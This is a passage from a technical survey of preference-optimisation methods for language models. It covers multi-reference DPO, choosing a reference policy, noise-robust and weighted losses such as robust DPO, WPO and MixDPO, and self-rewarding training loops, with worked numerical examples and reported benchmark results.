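This is a weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities, and MRPO is ordinary DPO with $\tilde\pi$ as the reference policy. In *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) later found the exact solution, which uses a weighted geometric mean instead. The solution follows from the identity $\sum_k \alpha_k \log(\pi/\pi_k) = \log(\pi/\prod_k \pi_k^{\alpha_k})$, which combines the penalties into one. The gap $d$ of the geometric mean is the weighted average of the references' gaps.

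### One pair and two references

For a given pair, every version has the gradient $-\beta\,w\,(g_c - g_r)$, and only the weight $w$ differs. The sum of losses averages the weights from the individual references, $w = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma(-m_k)$. MRPO combines the references and then computes one weight, $w = \sigma(-\tilde m)$, where $\tilde m$ is the margin relative to $\tilde\pi$.

Suppose reference A gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110, while reference B gives −120 and −100. The gap, chosen minus rejected, is +10 for A and −20 for B. Gaps of this size are ordinary, since *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 47 for the gap. Training starts from a copy of A, with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights on the references. The last column repeats the calculation after adding 30 to both of B's log-probabilities,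 which leaves B's gap unchanged.

| Loss | Margin | Weight | Weight with B raised by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| DPO with B | 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0 and 3 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Exact solution (geometric mean) | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| MRPO (harmonic mean) | 2 | 0.119 | 0.500 |

When probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, their harmonic mean lies close to the smallest. MRPO's virtual reference therefore takes the chosen answer's value from B and the rejected answer's from A, which gives a gap of −10. In the last column both values come from A, so B has almost no effect. MRPO depends on how much probability each reference assigns to the two answers overall, as well as on which one it ranks higher. The other versions depend only on the gaps.

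Le and colleagues argue that MRPO is better than the sum because it gives a pair more weight when its margins are negative and less when they are positive. They assume the references are close enough that all the margins have the same sign. The last column is a counterexample to their formal statement, because MRPO gives the pair almost twice the weight that the sum does even though neither margin is negative. A and B are far apart, but the proof uses only the assumption that the margins share a sign.

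Models from different families can differ by hundreds of units in log-probability, which made training unstable. Le and colleagues therefore clip each additional reference's log-probability to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the first reference's. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, B's −120 becomes −110, and MRPO's weight in the first case rises from 0.119 to 0.269. In their full method, $\epsilon$ varies with the answer and is smaller for answers to which the references assign higher probability. They also set $\alpha_k$ separately for each pair, in proportion to the absolute value of the reference's gap. In the example, B would get two thirds of the weight, although it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

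### What MRPO gained over ordinary DPO

The main experiments use two 7B chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from the Mistral family. One is trained and also serves as the first reference, and the other is the second reference. The figures are preference accuracies, the percentage of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward.

| Dataset | Llama, DPO | Llama, MRPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, MRPO |
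|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 68.9 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Nectar | 75.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

Llama gained 3 to 5 points with Mistral, the stronger model on these tasks, as a second reference, while Mistral gained about 1 point or less from Llama. In six further tests with small datasets, MRPO always beat DPO, while the sum of losses did worse than DPO in four. Clipping was essential to MRPO, since Llama's accuracy on a small set of mathematics pairs was 61% with MRPO, 45% with MRPO without clipping and 54% with DPO.

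These accuracies depend partly on the reference models, because the implicit reward contains the reference policy. MRPO's score therefore includes log-probabilities from the second model, which the trained model doesn't use when it writes answers. On benchmarks, which avoid this problem, MRPO with three references beat DPO by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the average of six knowledge and reasoning tests. For Mistral, the whole gain came from the arithmetic test GSM8K, where the score rose from 53.7% to 60.5%. TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, gained only 0.2 points from having Mistral as a second reference.

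Le and colleagues also never trained Llama with Mistral as the only reference. They always used the initial model as DPO's reference, so their results can't show whether the gain requires several references or just a different one.

### Seven references for one small model

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, ran that missing comparison in December 2025. They trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct with seven references: the model itself, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Yi 1.5 9B and Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters. The data were 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. They tested these ways of setting the weights:

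| Scheme | What determines a reference's weight |
|---|---|
| Original | Absolute gap on the current pair |
| Validation confidence | Average absolute gap on validation pairs |
| Validation accuracy | Share of validation pairs in the right order |
| Sliding window | Absolute gap on the previous batch; a variant gives all the weight to the top reference |
| Thompson sampling | One reference per batch, more often one whose earlier use raised validation accuracy |

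Accuracy here is the share of 1,000 test pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher average log-probability per token. This measure is fairer than the accuracy used for MRPO because it involves only the trained model. The paper shows the results in a bar chart without exact values. On SafeRLHF, single-reference DPO beat every multi-reference scheme with six of the seven references it was tried with. On UltraFeedback, only the scheme that combines validation accuracy with the sum of losses beat the single references, and its lead was small relative to the error bars, which come from three runs. The new schemes all beat the original one on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original scheme failed within five batches because its gradients were no longer valid numbers.

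Weighting by confidence worked poorly because Phi-3 had the largest gaps but was often wrong. The confidence-based schemes gave it most of the weight and performed about as badly as DPO with Phi-3 alone. The original scheme takes the absolute value of the gap, so swapping a pair's labels leaves its weights unchanged. This contradicts Wu and Echarghaoui's other objection, that the scheme uses each pair's label to set that pair's weights and would therefore encourage overfitting.

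They attribute the advantage of single references to multiple references pulling the gradient in conflicting directions. This can't happen for any one pair, because every reference gives the direction $g_c - g_r$ with a positive weight. References can differ only in how much weight they give each pair.

In this experiment, the references could hardly differ even in that. All the losses use average log-probabilities per token, with $\beta = 0.1$. If a reference's averages for the two answers differ by 0.5, it shifts the margin by only 0.05, which changes a weight of 0.500 to 0.488. Such a small effect would explain why six of the seven references performed much alike, but it makes the poorer results of the combined losses harder to explain. The study also used only one 0.5B model, did not fully tune $\beta$ or the learning rate, and omitted from its MRPO loss the clipping that Le and colleagues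 found necessary. The study gives developers no reason to prefer several references, but it is weak evidence that larger models couldn't benefit from them.

### Choosing a single reference

In the best-known test of stronger references, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7B SFT models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, at the best $\beta$ for each combination.

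| Reference policy | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| The SFT model itself | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4 | 11.2 |

They concluded that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the trained model, and that this compatibility probably comes from similar architecture or pre-training data. The two models need not share a tokenizer, since Tülu 2 improved with Llama 3 as its reference even though they split text differently. The evidence for the rule is weak. Tülu 2's gain from Llama 3 is only 0.7 points, less than the sampling error. Mistral's gain of 4 points is more convincing, but its reference scored 20.6%, so a developer could have used the reference model directly.

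The best $\beta$ also depends on the reference. It was 0.01 or 0.02 with the SFT model as the reference, and 1.0 with the stronger reference that suited each model. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tülu 2 degenerated at every tested $\beta$ of 0.1 or below. Comparing references at one fixed $\beta$ can therefore be misleading.

Later work suggests that a model's general strength is a poor guide to how well it will serve as a reference. In the seven-reference study, the correlation between a reference's own accuracy and that of the model trained with it was 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, compared three versions of Llama 3 8B as references for UltraFeedback. The stronger versions were less likely to give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, but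 even the version trained with SimPO did so on about 45% of pairs.

When the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, DPO reduces the pair's weight too early. With $\beta = 1$, a reference gap of −3 and a current gap of −1, the margin is +2 and the weight is only 0.12, although the trained model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Yuan and colleagues replace negative reference gaps with zero, which raises the weight to 0.73 in this example. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on chat benchmarks. The change also increases the weight of mislabelled pairs that the reference ranked correctly, so its benefit may depend on clean labels.

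*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* tested the opposite case by corrupting the reference at three levels and training on clean pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate was 16.8% at the mildest level and 15.0% and 15.4% at the other two. But training also started from the corrupted model, so the drop can't be attributed to the reference alone.

The choice of reference probably matters less for on-policy pairs. A reference has no influence on a pair when its gap between the two answers is zero. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), the reference's gaps on UltraFeedback prompts were closer to zero and varied less when the model had written both answers itself.

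### Merging checkpoints between rounds

Several models can also contribute to a single reference. In iterative DPO, the model answers the prompts again in each round, a judge labels the new pairs, and the model from the previous round becomes the reference. Any errors that the previous model learned from wrong labels then carry over into the next round. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead builds the reference by averaging the parameters of all the checkpoints so far. It sets the averaging weights so that the merged model favours the chosen answers, with a penalty that keeps any one checkpoint from dominating.

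In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained for three rounds on HH-RLHF prompts with 10% of the labels reversed. Ordinary iterative DPO won 61.5% of comparisons against the SFT model after the second round and 59.7% after the third. Averaging checkpoints with equal weights raised the third-round figure to 63.7%, and using learned weights raised it to 68.4%. A single-reference loss designed for noisy labels reached 65.9%, so much of the gain doesn't require merging checkpoints. With half the labels reversed, merging and ordinary iterative DPO both ended near 50%. Averaging parameters requires checkpoints of the same architecture, so this method can't combine Llama with Mistral.

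### Memory and computation

A developer doesn't need to keep every reference in memory during training. If the dataset is fixed, they can run each reference once, store its log-probabilities for the two answers in each pair, and unload it. For seven references and UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, that is about 854,000 numbers, or 3.4 megabytes at four bytes each. Wu and Echarghaoui cached the values this way. Their seven models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so keeping them loaded would take about 88 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

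Even with caching, each reference must score the training pairs once. For a reference the same size as the trained model, this takes about a third as much computation as a plain DPO run. The seven references together have 88 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, so scoring the pairs with all of them takes roughly as much computation as 29 plain DPO runs of that model. This is easier to justify if the developer reuses the stored values in many runs. In iterative DPO, the answers and the reference change every round, so the developer has to recompute the values each time, with or without merging.

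## When is it better to weight a pair than to drop it?

An extra reference policy changes a pair's weight indirectly, but a developer can also set the weight directly by multiplying the pair's loss by a number. A filter uses only weights of 1 and 0. Graded weights look preferable when a score is informative on average but often wrong about individual pairs, because a misjudged pair then loses only part of its influence.

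The simplest graded weight is the external margin, so a pair with a gap of 4 counts twice as much as one with a gap of 2. Most methods change the loss instead, and the right change depends on what is wrong with the data. For example, correcting for reversed labels doesn't help with a pair whose answers the model would never write.

### Losses that expect wrong labels

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, whether people or language models did the labelling. Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023, assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed. It mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite one:

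$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, pointed out that this mixture is biased. Averaged over random flips, it doesn't equal the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO loss does, because it subtracts the second term and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

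Both losses push in the same direction as DPO and differ only in the weight. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the weights simplify to

$$w_{\mathrm{smooth}} = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon, \qquad w_{\mathrm{robust}} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Label smoothing subtracts a constant from every pair's weight, and robust DPO adds one. Suppose the model ranks ten similar pairs correctly by a margin of 2, but one of the ten labels is wrong. Under plain DPO, nine pairs push the margin up with a weight of 0.119 each, and the mislabelled one pushes it down with a weight of 0.881. The net push is 0.19, compared with 1.19 if all ten labels were right. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the two weights to 0.244 and 1.006, which brings the net push back to 1.19. Label smoothing with the same $\varepsilon$ lowers the plain DPO weights to 0.019 and 0.781, which makes the net push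 −0.61, so training reduces the margin.

Label smoothing therefore limits how far the model goes to fit any label, right or wrong, but doesn't undo the errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training stops widening a pair's margin when it reaches 2.2. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the value in Gao and colleagues' comparison, it stops at 0.41. This limit helps most when a model trains long enough to memorise wrong labels.

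Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the loss keeps decreasing without limit as the margin grows, even on a wrong label that the model has already memorised. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this lower bound is 2 and every weight lies between 2 and 3, so the distinctions DPO makes between pairs almost disappear.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified log-linear model, a noise rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound on the estimation error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Keeping the same bound takes 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and HH-RLHF, robust DPO withstood added noise better than plain DPO or label smoothing. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse the more realistic case where training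 stops after a limited number of steps, and describe how generalisation worsens as the noise rate rises.

The proof for robust DPO assumes a known flip rate $\varepsilon$ that is the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Labellers probably make more mistakes on close pairs. If they reverse 30% of those and 2% of the clear ones, a shared $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 corrects the close pairs too little and the clear ones too much. *RE-PO* avoids this by estimating a separate reliability for each label. No correction for random flips can remove a consistent bias, such as a labeller's preference for long answers.

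*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) similarly found that DPO handles noise in individual answers fairly well but reversed pairs poorly. Its method, Dr. DPO, adds a parameter $\beta'$ that shifts weight between pairs. The default of 1.0 worked in its experiments, but other data may need a different value, according to the paper.

### Target margins set for each pair

Another way to change the weight is to require a margin. With a target $\gamma$, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$ and the weight $\sigma(\gamma-m)$, so a higher target keeps a pair's weight up for longer. SimPO uses one target for all pairs. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own, by minimising

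$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i)\big] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

where $p_0$ is uniform. The first term alone would lower every target, most strongly for pairs with small margins. The penalty keeps the targets close to equal, and $\tau$ sets how close. In their plots, the resulting target rises with the margin along an S-shaped curve. The method, $\gamma$-PO, thus trusts pairs that the model already ranks clearly and eases off on the others.

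The table compares these losses on a clear pair, an ambiguous pair and a pair whose label is the opposite of the model's ranking. The filter keeps pairs with a margin above 1, and both noise losses use $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The separate targets, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, are invented and average to the shared target of 0.5.

| Loss | Clear ($m=2$) | Ambiguous ($m=0$) | Contradicted ($m=-2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
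| Plain DPO | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| DPO after a filter | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.019 | 0.400 | 0.781 |
| Robust DPO | 0.244 | 0.625 | 1.006 |
| Shared target | 0.182 | 0.622 | 0.924 |
| Separate targets | 0.231 | 0.599 | 0.909 |

Only the filter gives the clear pair more weight than the ambiguous one. Separate targets shift weight towards the clear pair, but the ambiguous pair still counts more than twice as much as the clear one. Label smoothing increases the imbalance. These losses will therefore be of little help to a developer who believes ambiguous pairs are harmful, at least at ordinary settings.

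Sun and colleagues tested their method on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding it to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. The two smallest gains are within the sampling error of about 1.4 points, and the largest is twice that error. The 4.4% average improvement in their abstract is a relative gain over the best competing method. For Llama, the relative gain is 2.0%, or 1.1 points. The method makes training less than 1% longer.

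They also reversed some of the labels. Their comparison includes a method they call rDPO, but the formula they print for it is label smoothing, so the comparison doesn't test the robust loss. The figures are length-controlled percentage win rates for Mistral 7B Instruct, with each method added to SimPO.

| Labels reversed | SimPO | Label smoothing | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 28.9 | 31.2 |
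| 10% | 26.2 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| 20% | 24.5 | 25.8 | 25.9 |

Label smoothing goes from slightly worse than SimPO to 1.3 points better as the noise increases, as expected of a noise correction. Separate targets stay 1.4 to 2.0 points ahead, so they seem to help for some reason other than noise. At 20% noise, $\beta$-SimPO, which filters out ambiguous pairs, reached 26.3%, so dropping pairs did as well as weighting them on this measure. On Arena-Hard, though, separate targets were 3 points ahead of $\beta$-SimPO.

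The main weakness of $\gamma$-PO is that it treats a small implicit margin as a sign of an uncertain label, so it gives the same low target to a tie and to a clear pair that the model hasn't learned yet.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, take the strength of a preference from labellers instead. People assign numerical ratings inconsistently, so the labeller sees two pairs and only decides which of them shows the stronger preference. The weaker pair's current implicit margin becomes the target for the stronger:

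$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m_{\mathrm{strong}} - \mathrm{clip}(m_{\mathrm{weak}})\big)$$

A slowly updated copy of the model computes the target, which is clipped between zero and a fixed maximum. The loss was unstable without these measures. No gradient flows through the target, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The method acts as a soft filter because a pair trains the model only when it is the stronger of the two being compared. If comparisons are drawn at random, a pair stronger than 90% of the others trains the model in 90% of its comparisons, and a pair stronger than only 10% does so in 10%. Comparing every pair with the same number of weaker pairs instead makes all pairs count about equally.

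On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, equal representation gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. It even beat DPO with the true rating gap as the target. However, its accuracy rose on weak preferences and fell on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues report that this change can lower the quality of the model's own answers. For generation, they recommend random comparisons, which favour strong pairs.

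The comparisons in these experiments came from UltraFeedback's ratings, so they agree with those ratings perfectly, which human comparisons would not. The method also needs two comparisons per pair by default. One pass over that data takes about as much compute as 2.7 plain DPO runs, by the arithmetic used for Selective DPO.

### Weighting by what the model would write

WPO (weighted preference optimisation) responds to a different problem. Some answers in public datasets come from such different models that the trained model would almost never produce them. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give such pairs less weight. They multiply the DPO loss by a factor for each answer, its average probability per token under the current model:

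$$a = w(y_c)\,w(y_r), \qquad w(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

If both answers in a pair have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, $a$ is 0.37. If both average −1.5, $a$ is 0.05, so the first pair counts 7.4 times as much as the second, whatever their margins are.

This raw factor also gives less weight to prompts on which the model is unsure. If the most probable next token has a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, choosing it gives a lower factor on the second prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If the next-token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, this sum is 0.82 and the top token's factor becomes 1.10. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38 and the factor becomes 1.32.

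On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B SFT model from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%. The standard deviations over five training runs were between 0.5 and 1.4 points. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. When the training data also included the models' own answers, the gain for Llama shrank to 1.6 points. That fits the explanation that WPO corrects for off-policy pairs, since on-policy pairs leave less to correct, but Mistral's gain did not shrink and was 4.1 points.

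For Mistral, WPO gains 3.8 points over Zhou and colleagues' own DPO runs. The lead looks larger in the Selective DPO comparison, at more than 9 points, because the DPO result there comes from another group.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that probability is the wrong weight for simulating on-policy data. The proper weight is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Answers that were likely under the model that wrote them already appear more often in the data, so weighting by probability counts their likelihood twice. WPO's weight is correct only if the original model gave every answer the same probability, which no language model does. The paper still calls the weight a reasonable heuristic. For UltraFeedback, the ratio would be hard to compute because some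 of the answers come from closed models such as GPT-4.

WPO's derivation assumes the labels are correct, so the method doesn't protect against wrong ones. A mislabelled pair gets a high weight if its answers are typical of the model's output. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, WPO also keeps DPO's objective of increasing the relative margin, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

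### Giving most weight to the best rejected answer

When a prompt has many answers, a developer can weight the rejected ones against each other. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS* (hard preference sampling), expand each prompt to about 100 scored answers. They take the best as the chosen answer and draw one rejected answer with probability

$$q(y) \propto e^{\gamma r(x,y)}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, rejected answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are drawn with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. When $\gamma = 5$, the answer with reward 2 is drawn 99% of the time. The reasoning for favoring high-reward rejected answers is that a model which can reject an answer almost as good as the chosen one will also reject worse ones.

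The experiments follow this reasoning only in part. In the theory $\gamma$ is above 1, but in training it rises from −5 to 5, so training starts with the worst rejected answers and ends with the hardest ones. Llama 3 8B trained this way on HH-RLHF had an average implicit margin of 2.72, versus 0.35 for DPO. That is weak evidence of better answers, because the loss itself increases the implicit margin. A separate reward model scored the two models' answers almost equally, at 0.430 and 0.431. Qwen 2.5 72B, used as a judge, preferred the new model's answers in 59% of comparisons and DPO's in 14%. On 30 questions, human raters gave the new model's answers 3.93 out of 5 and DPO's 3.82.

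The DPO baseline pairs the best answer with the worst. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, less extreme rejected answers worked better, and the hardest ones gave the worst results. Hard preference sampling's gain over the baseline may therefore come mostly from no longer relying on the worst answer, and little from the hardest ones. The method also assumes that every answer below the top one deserves rejection. If several answers are equally good, it trains the model against good answers and relies on the reward model where small scoring errors decide the order.

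### A different loss for close pairs

None of these methods helps much when two answers are of equal quality. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) sampled two answers per prompt from the SFT model and trained with DPO on the pairs whose reward model scores clearly differed. It dropped the other pairs but used their prompts for reinforcement learning. On Reddit summaries, the resulting Llama 2 7B model scored 3.78, compared with 2.91 for DPO and 3.46 for reinforcement learning alone. These scores came from the same reward model that guided the training, so the comparison favours the mixed method and reinforcement learning over DPO.

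MixDPO, which Pang and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces the reinforcement learning stage with supervised training. Let $M$ be the gap between the two answers' ratings in the dataset. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(m) & \text{if } M \ge \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) & \text{if } M < \tau \end{cases}$$

Training starts with DPO on the pairs with the largest gaps and continues in descending order until the gap falls below $\tau$. Ordinary SFT then uses only the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. At the default threshold of 0.5, this applies to about 12% of UltraFeedback. The ratings come with the data, so the method needs no scorer and takes slightly less computation than a plain DPO run.

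One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a creative word in a sentence about a brainstorming session. Both answers choose "infuse" and have a rating of 8, and they differ only in that one uses "into" and the other "to". DPO has to make one of these sentences more likely and the other less likely, which can cause likelihood displacement. SFT avoids this conflict because it trains only on the chosen answer. A wrong label also matters less with SFT, because the model then imitates an answer that is just as good. This assumes that chosen answers are worth imitating.

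Pang and colleagues first checked that DPO does worse on close pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. Both win rates fell from the band with the largest gaps to the one with the smallest, and on the closest pairs the training loss fell more slowly and the implicit margins stayed smaller. They also trained on 2,000 pairs with tied ratings. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 2.7% when both answers were good and 2.9% when both were bad, below the SFT model's 3.7%. So under DPO, the quality of the answers hardly matters when their ratings are tied.

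In the ablation described earlier, SFT on the close pairs raised the length-controlled win rate compared with dropping them, but slightly lowered the raw win rate. The SFT stage therefore can't explain why the raw win rate rose from 16.8% with plain DPO to 36.7% with MixDPO. That rise must come from the DPO stage, through the sorting, the removal of close pairs or the training settings. The SimPO researchers had released the plain DPO model, while Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for their own model.

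The following results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, show how narrow the benefit of SFT is.

| Training | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| Plain DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| MixDPO, $\tau=0.5$ (7,387 pairs to SFT) | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| MixDPO, $\tau=1$ (18,653 pairs to SFT) | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| MixDPO, $\tau=1.5$ (30,653 pairs to SFT) | 3.80 | 2.61 |
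| DPO with an SFT term on every pair | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| SFT on all chosen answers, no DPO | 0.27 | 1.74 |
| DPO without the 10% most similar pairs (CHES) | 8.13 | 13.91 |

The length-controlled win rate is already below plain DPO's at a threshold of 1, and it is back at the SFT model's level at 1.5. Training on all the chosen answers does even more harm. Imitating UltraFeedback's chosen answers in bulk evidently works poorly, so the gain from the last 12% needs an explanation. A short SFT stage may mainly correct the length of the answers. Pang and colleagues say that it counteracts overly long responses, and the improvement appears only when the win rate is corrected for length. Running the SFT stage on an equal number of randomly selected pairs would test whether using the close pairs matters.

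An experiment on rating errors comes close to that test. Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the closest pairs went to DPO and the next-closest to SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO, and the raw win rate fell from 36.7% to 30.3%, still well above plain DPO. Which pairs go to which stage does seem to matter, although the swap changed both stages at once. The result also means that a moderate error in the ratings can cancel the whole length-controlled gain.

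The choice of score is less settled than the paper suggests. Replacing the ratings with margins from a reward model lowered the result to 7.1%, but that run also used a tenth of the learning rate. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, reward-model scores and fresh ratings from GPT-4o-mini worked about equally well, at 29.0% and 29.5%, compared with 19.5% for DPO.

MixDPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with Mistral 7B (7.7% against 5.1%), with Qwen 2.5 7B (3.5% against 2.4%) and on Argilla-7k (9.2% against 2.9%). On Arena-Hard, however, Llama scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO. Outside chat, MixDPO had its clearest advantage in arithmetic. Mistral's GSM8K score stayed at 38.5% with MixDPO but fell to 30.5% with DPO. For Llama, the two methods were only 1.5 points apart.

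## How does a model make and score its own preference pairs?

In self-rewarding methods, the model being trained labels its own preference pairs. It writes several answers to a prompt, scores them and then trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. Most of the methods described so far instead get their labels from people, a reward model or another language model. Self-rewarding needs no new labels from these sources, and the scoring might improve along with the answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with Llama 2 70B as the base model.

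### The original loop

1. Fine-tune the base model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, together with 1,630 examples of judging.
2. Generate new prompts. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) does this, guided by eight example prompts.
3. Sample four answers to each prompt from the current model.
4. Have the same model score each answer three times under a judging prompt, and average the scores.
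5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
6. Train the current model on the pairs with DPO, and return to step 3.

Under the judging prompt, the model writes a short justification and then gives a score of up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. To make the judging examples in step 1, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 answers, had it write justifications and scores for Open Assistant answers that people had already ranked, and kept the examples whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

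The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The paper counts three iterations because it includes the fine-tuned model as the first, but only the other two used preference training.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the model writes four answers and gives them these invented scores:

| Answer | Length (characters) | Three judgements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
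| B | 1,100 | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| C | 700 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |
| D | 1,500 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |

With only the first judgement, every answer scores 4, so the loop drops the prompt. With only the second, A ties with B and C ties with D. Averaging the judgements gives all four answers different scores, so the loop trains the model to prefer A to C, with a margin of 1.33.

The pairing rule discards B and D, while the tie rule discards whole prompts and can remove most of the data if the model is a poor judge. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the model often failed to give a valid score, and its valid scores typically converged on 4. The same number of prompts then produced only 541 pairs in the first round instead of 3,964, and the resulting models performed far worse.

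However, the tie rule does little to remove pairs of equally good answers. If a prompt has four equally good answers, and each judgement gives a 4 with probability 70% and a 3 or a 5 with probability 15% each, then all four answers tie 24% of the time after one judgement per answer, but only 4% of the time after averaging three. Averaging makes each score more accurate but exact ties rarer, so more of these prompts yield a pair whose label is pure chance. The original loop has no minimum margin, so one extra point in one of three judgements is enough to create a pair. A minimum margin would exclude many of these pairs.

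### What the original experiment found

The win rates below are raw rates on AlpacaEval 2. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Judging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | not reported | not reported | 65.1 |
| SFT on answers and judging examples | 9.9 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
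| After one round of DPO | 15.4 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.4 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. Later models beat the SFT model by wider margins, though length could have influenced those judgements too.

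The judging accuracy is the more unusual result, because DPO trained the model on answers, not judgements. But the human-ranked examples account for 13.6 points of the improvement and the two rounds of DPO for only 3. The test set has about 190 prompts with roughly three answers each, or perhaps 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of almost 2 points. The correlation between the model's ranking and the human one also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35, so a small real improvement is plausible. The wording of the judging prompt had a much larger effect. The model trained on answers alone agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt used an additive five-point scale, but on only 26.6% when it used a multiple-choice version.

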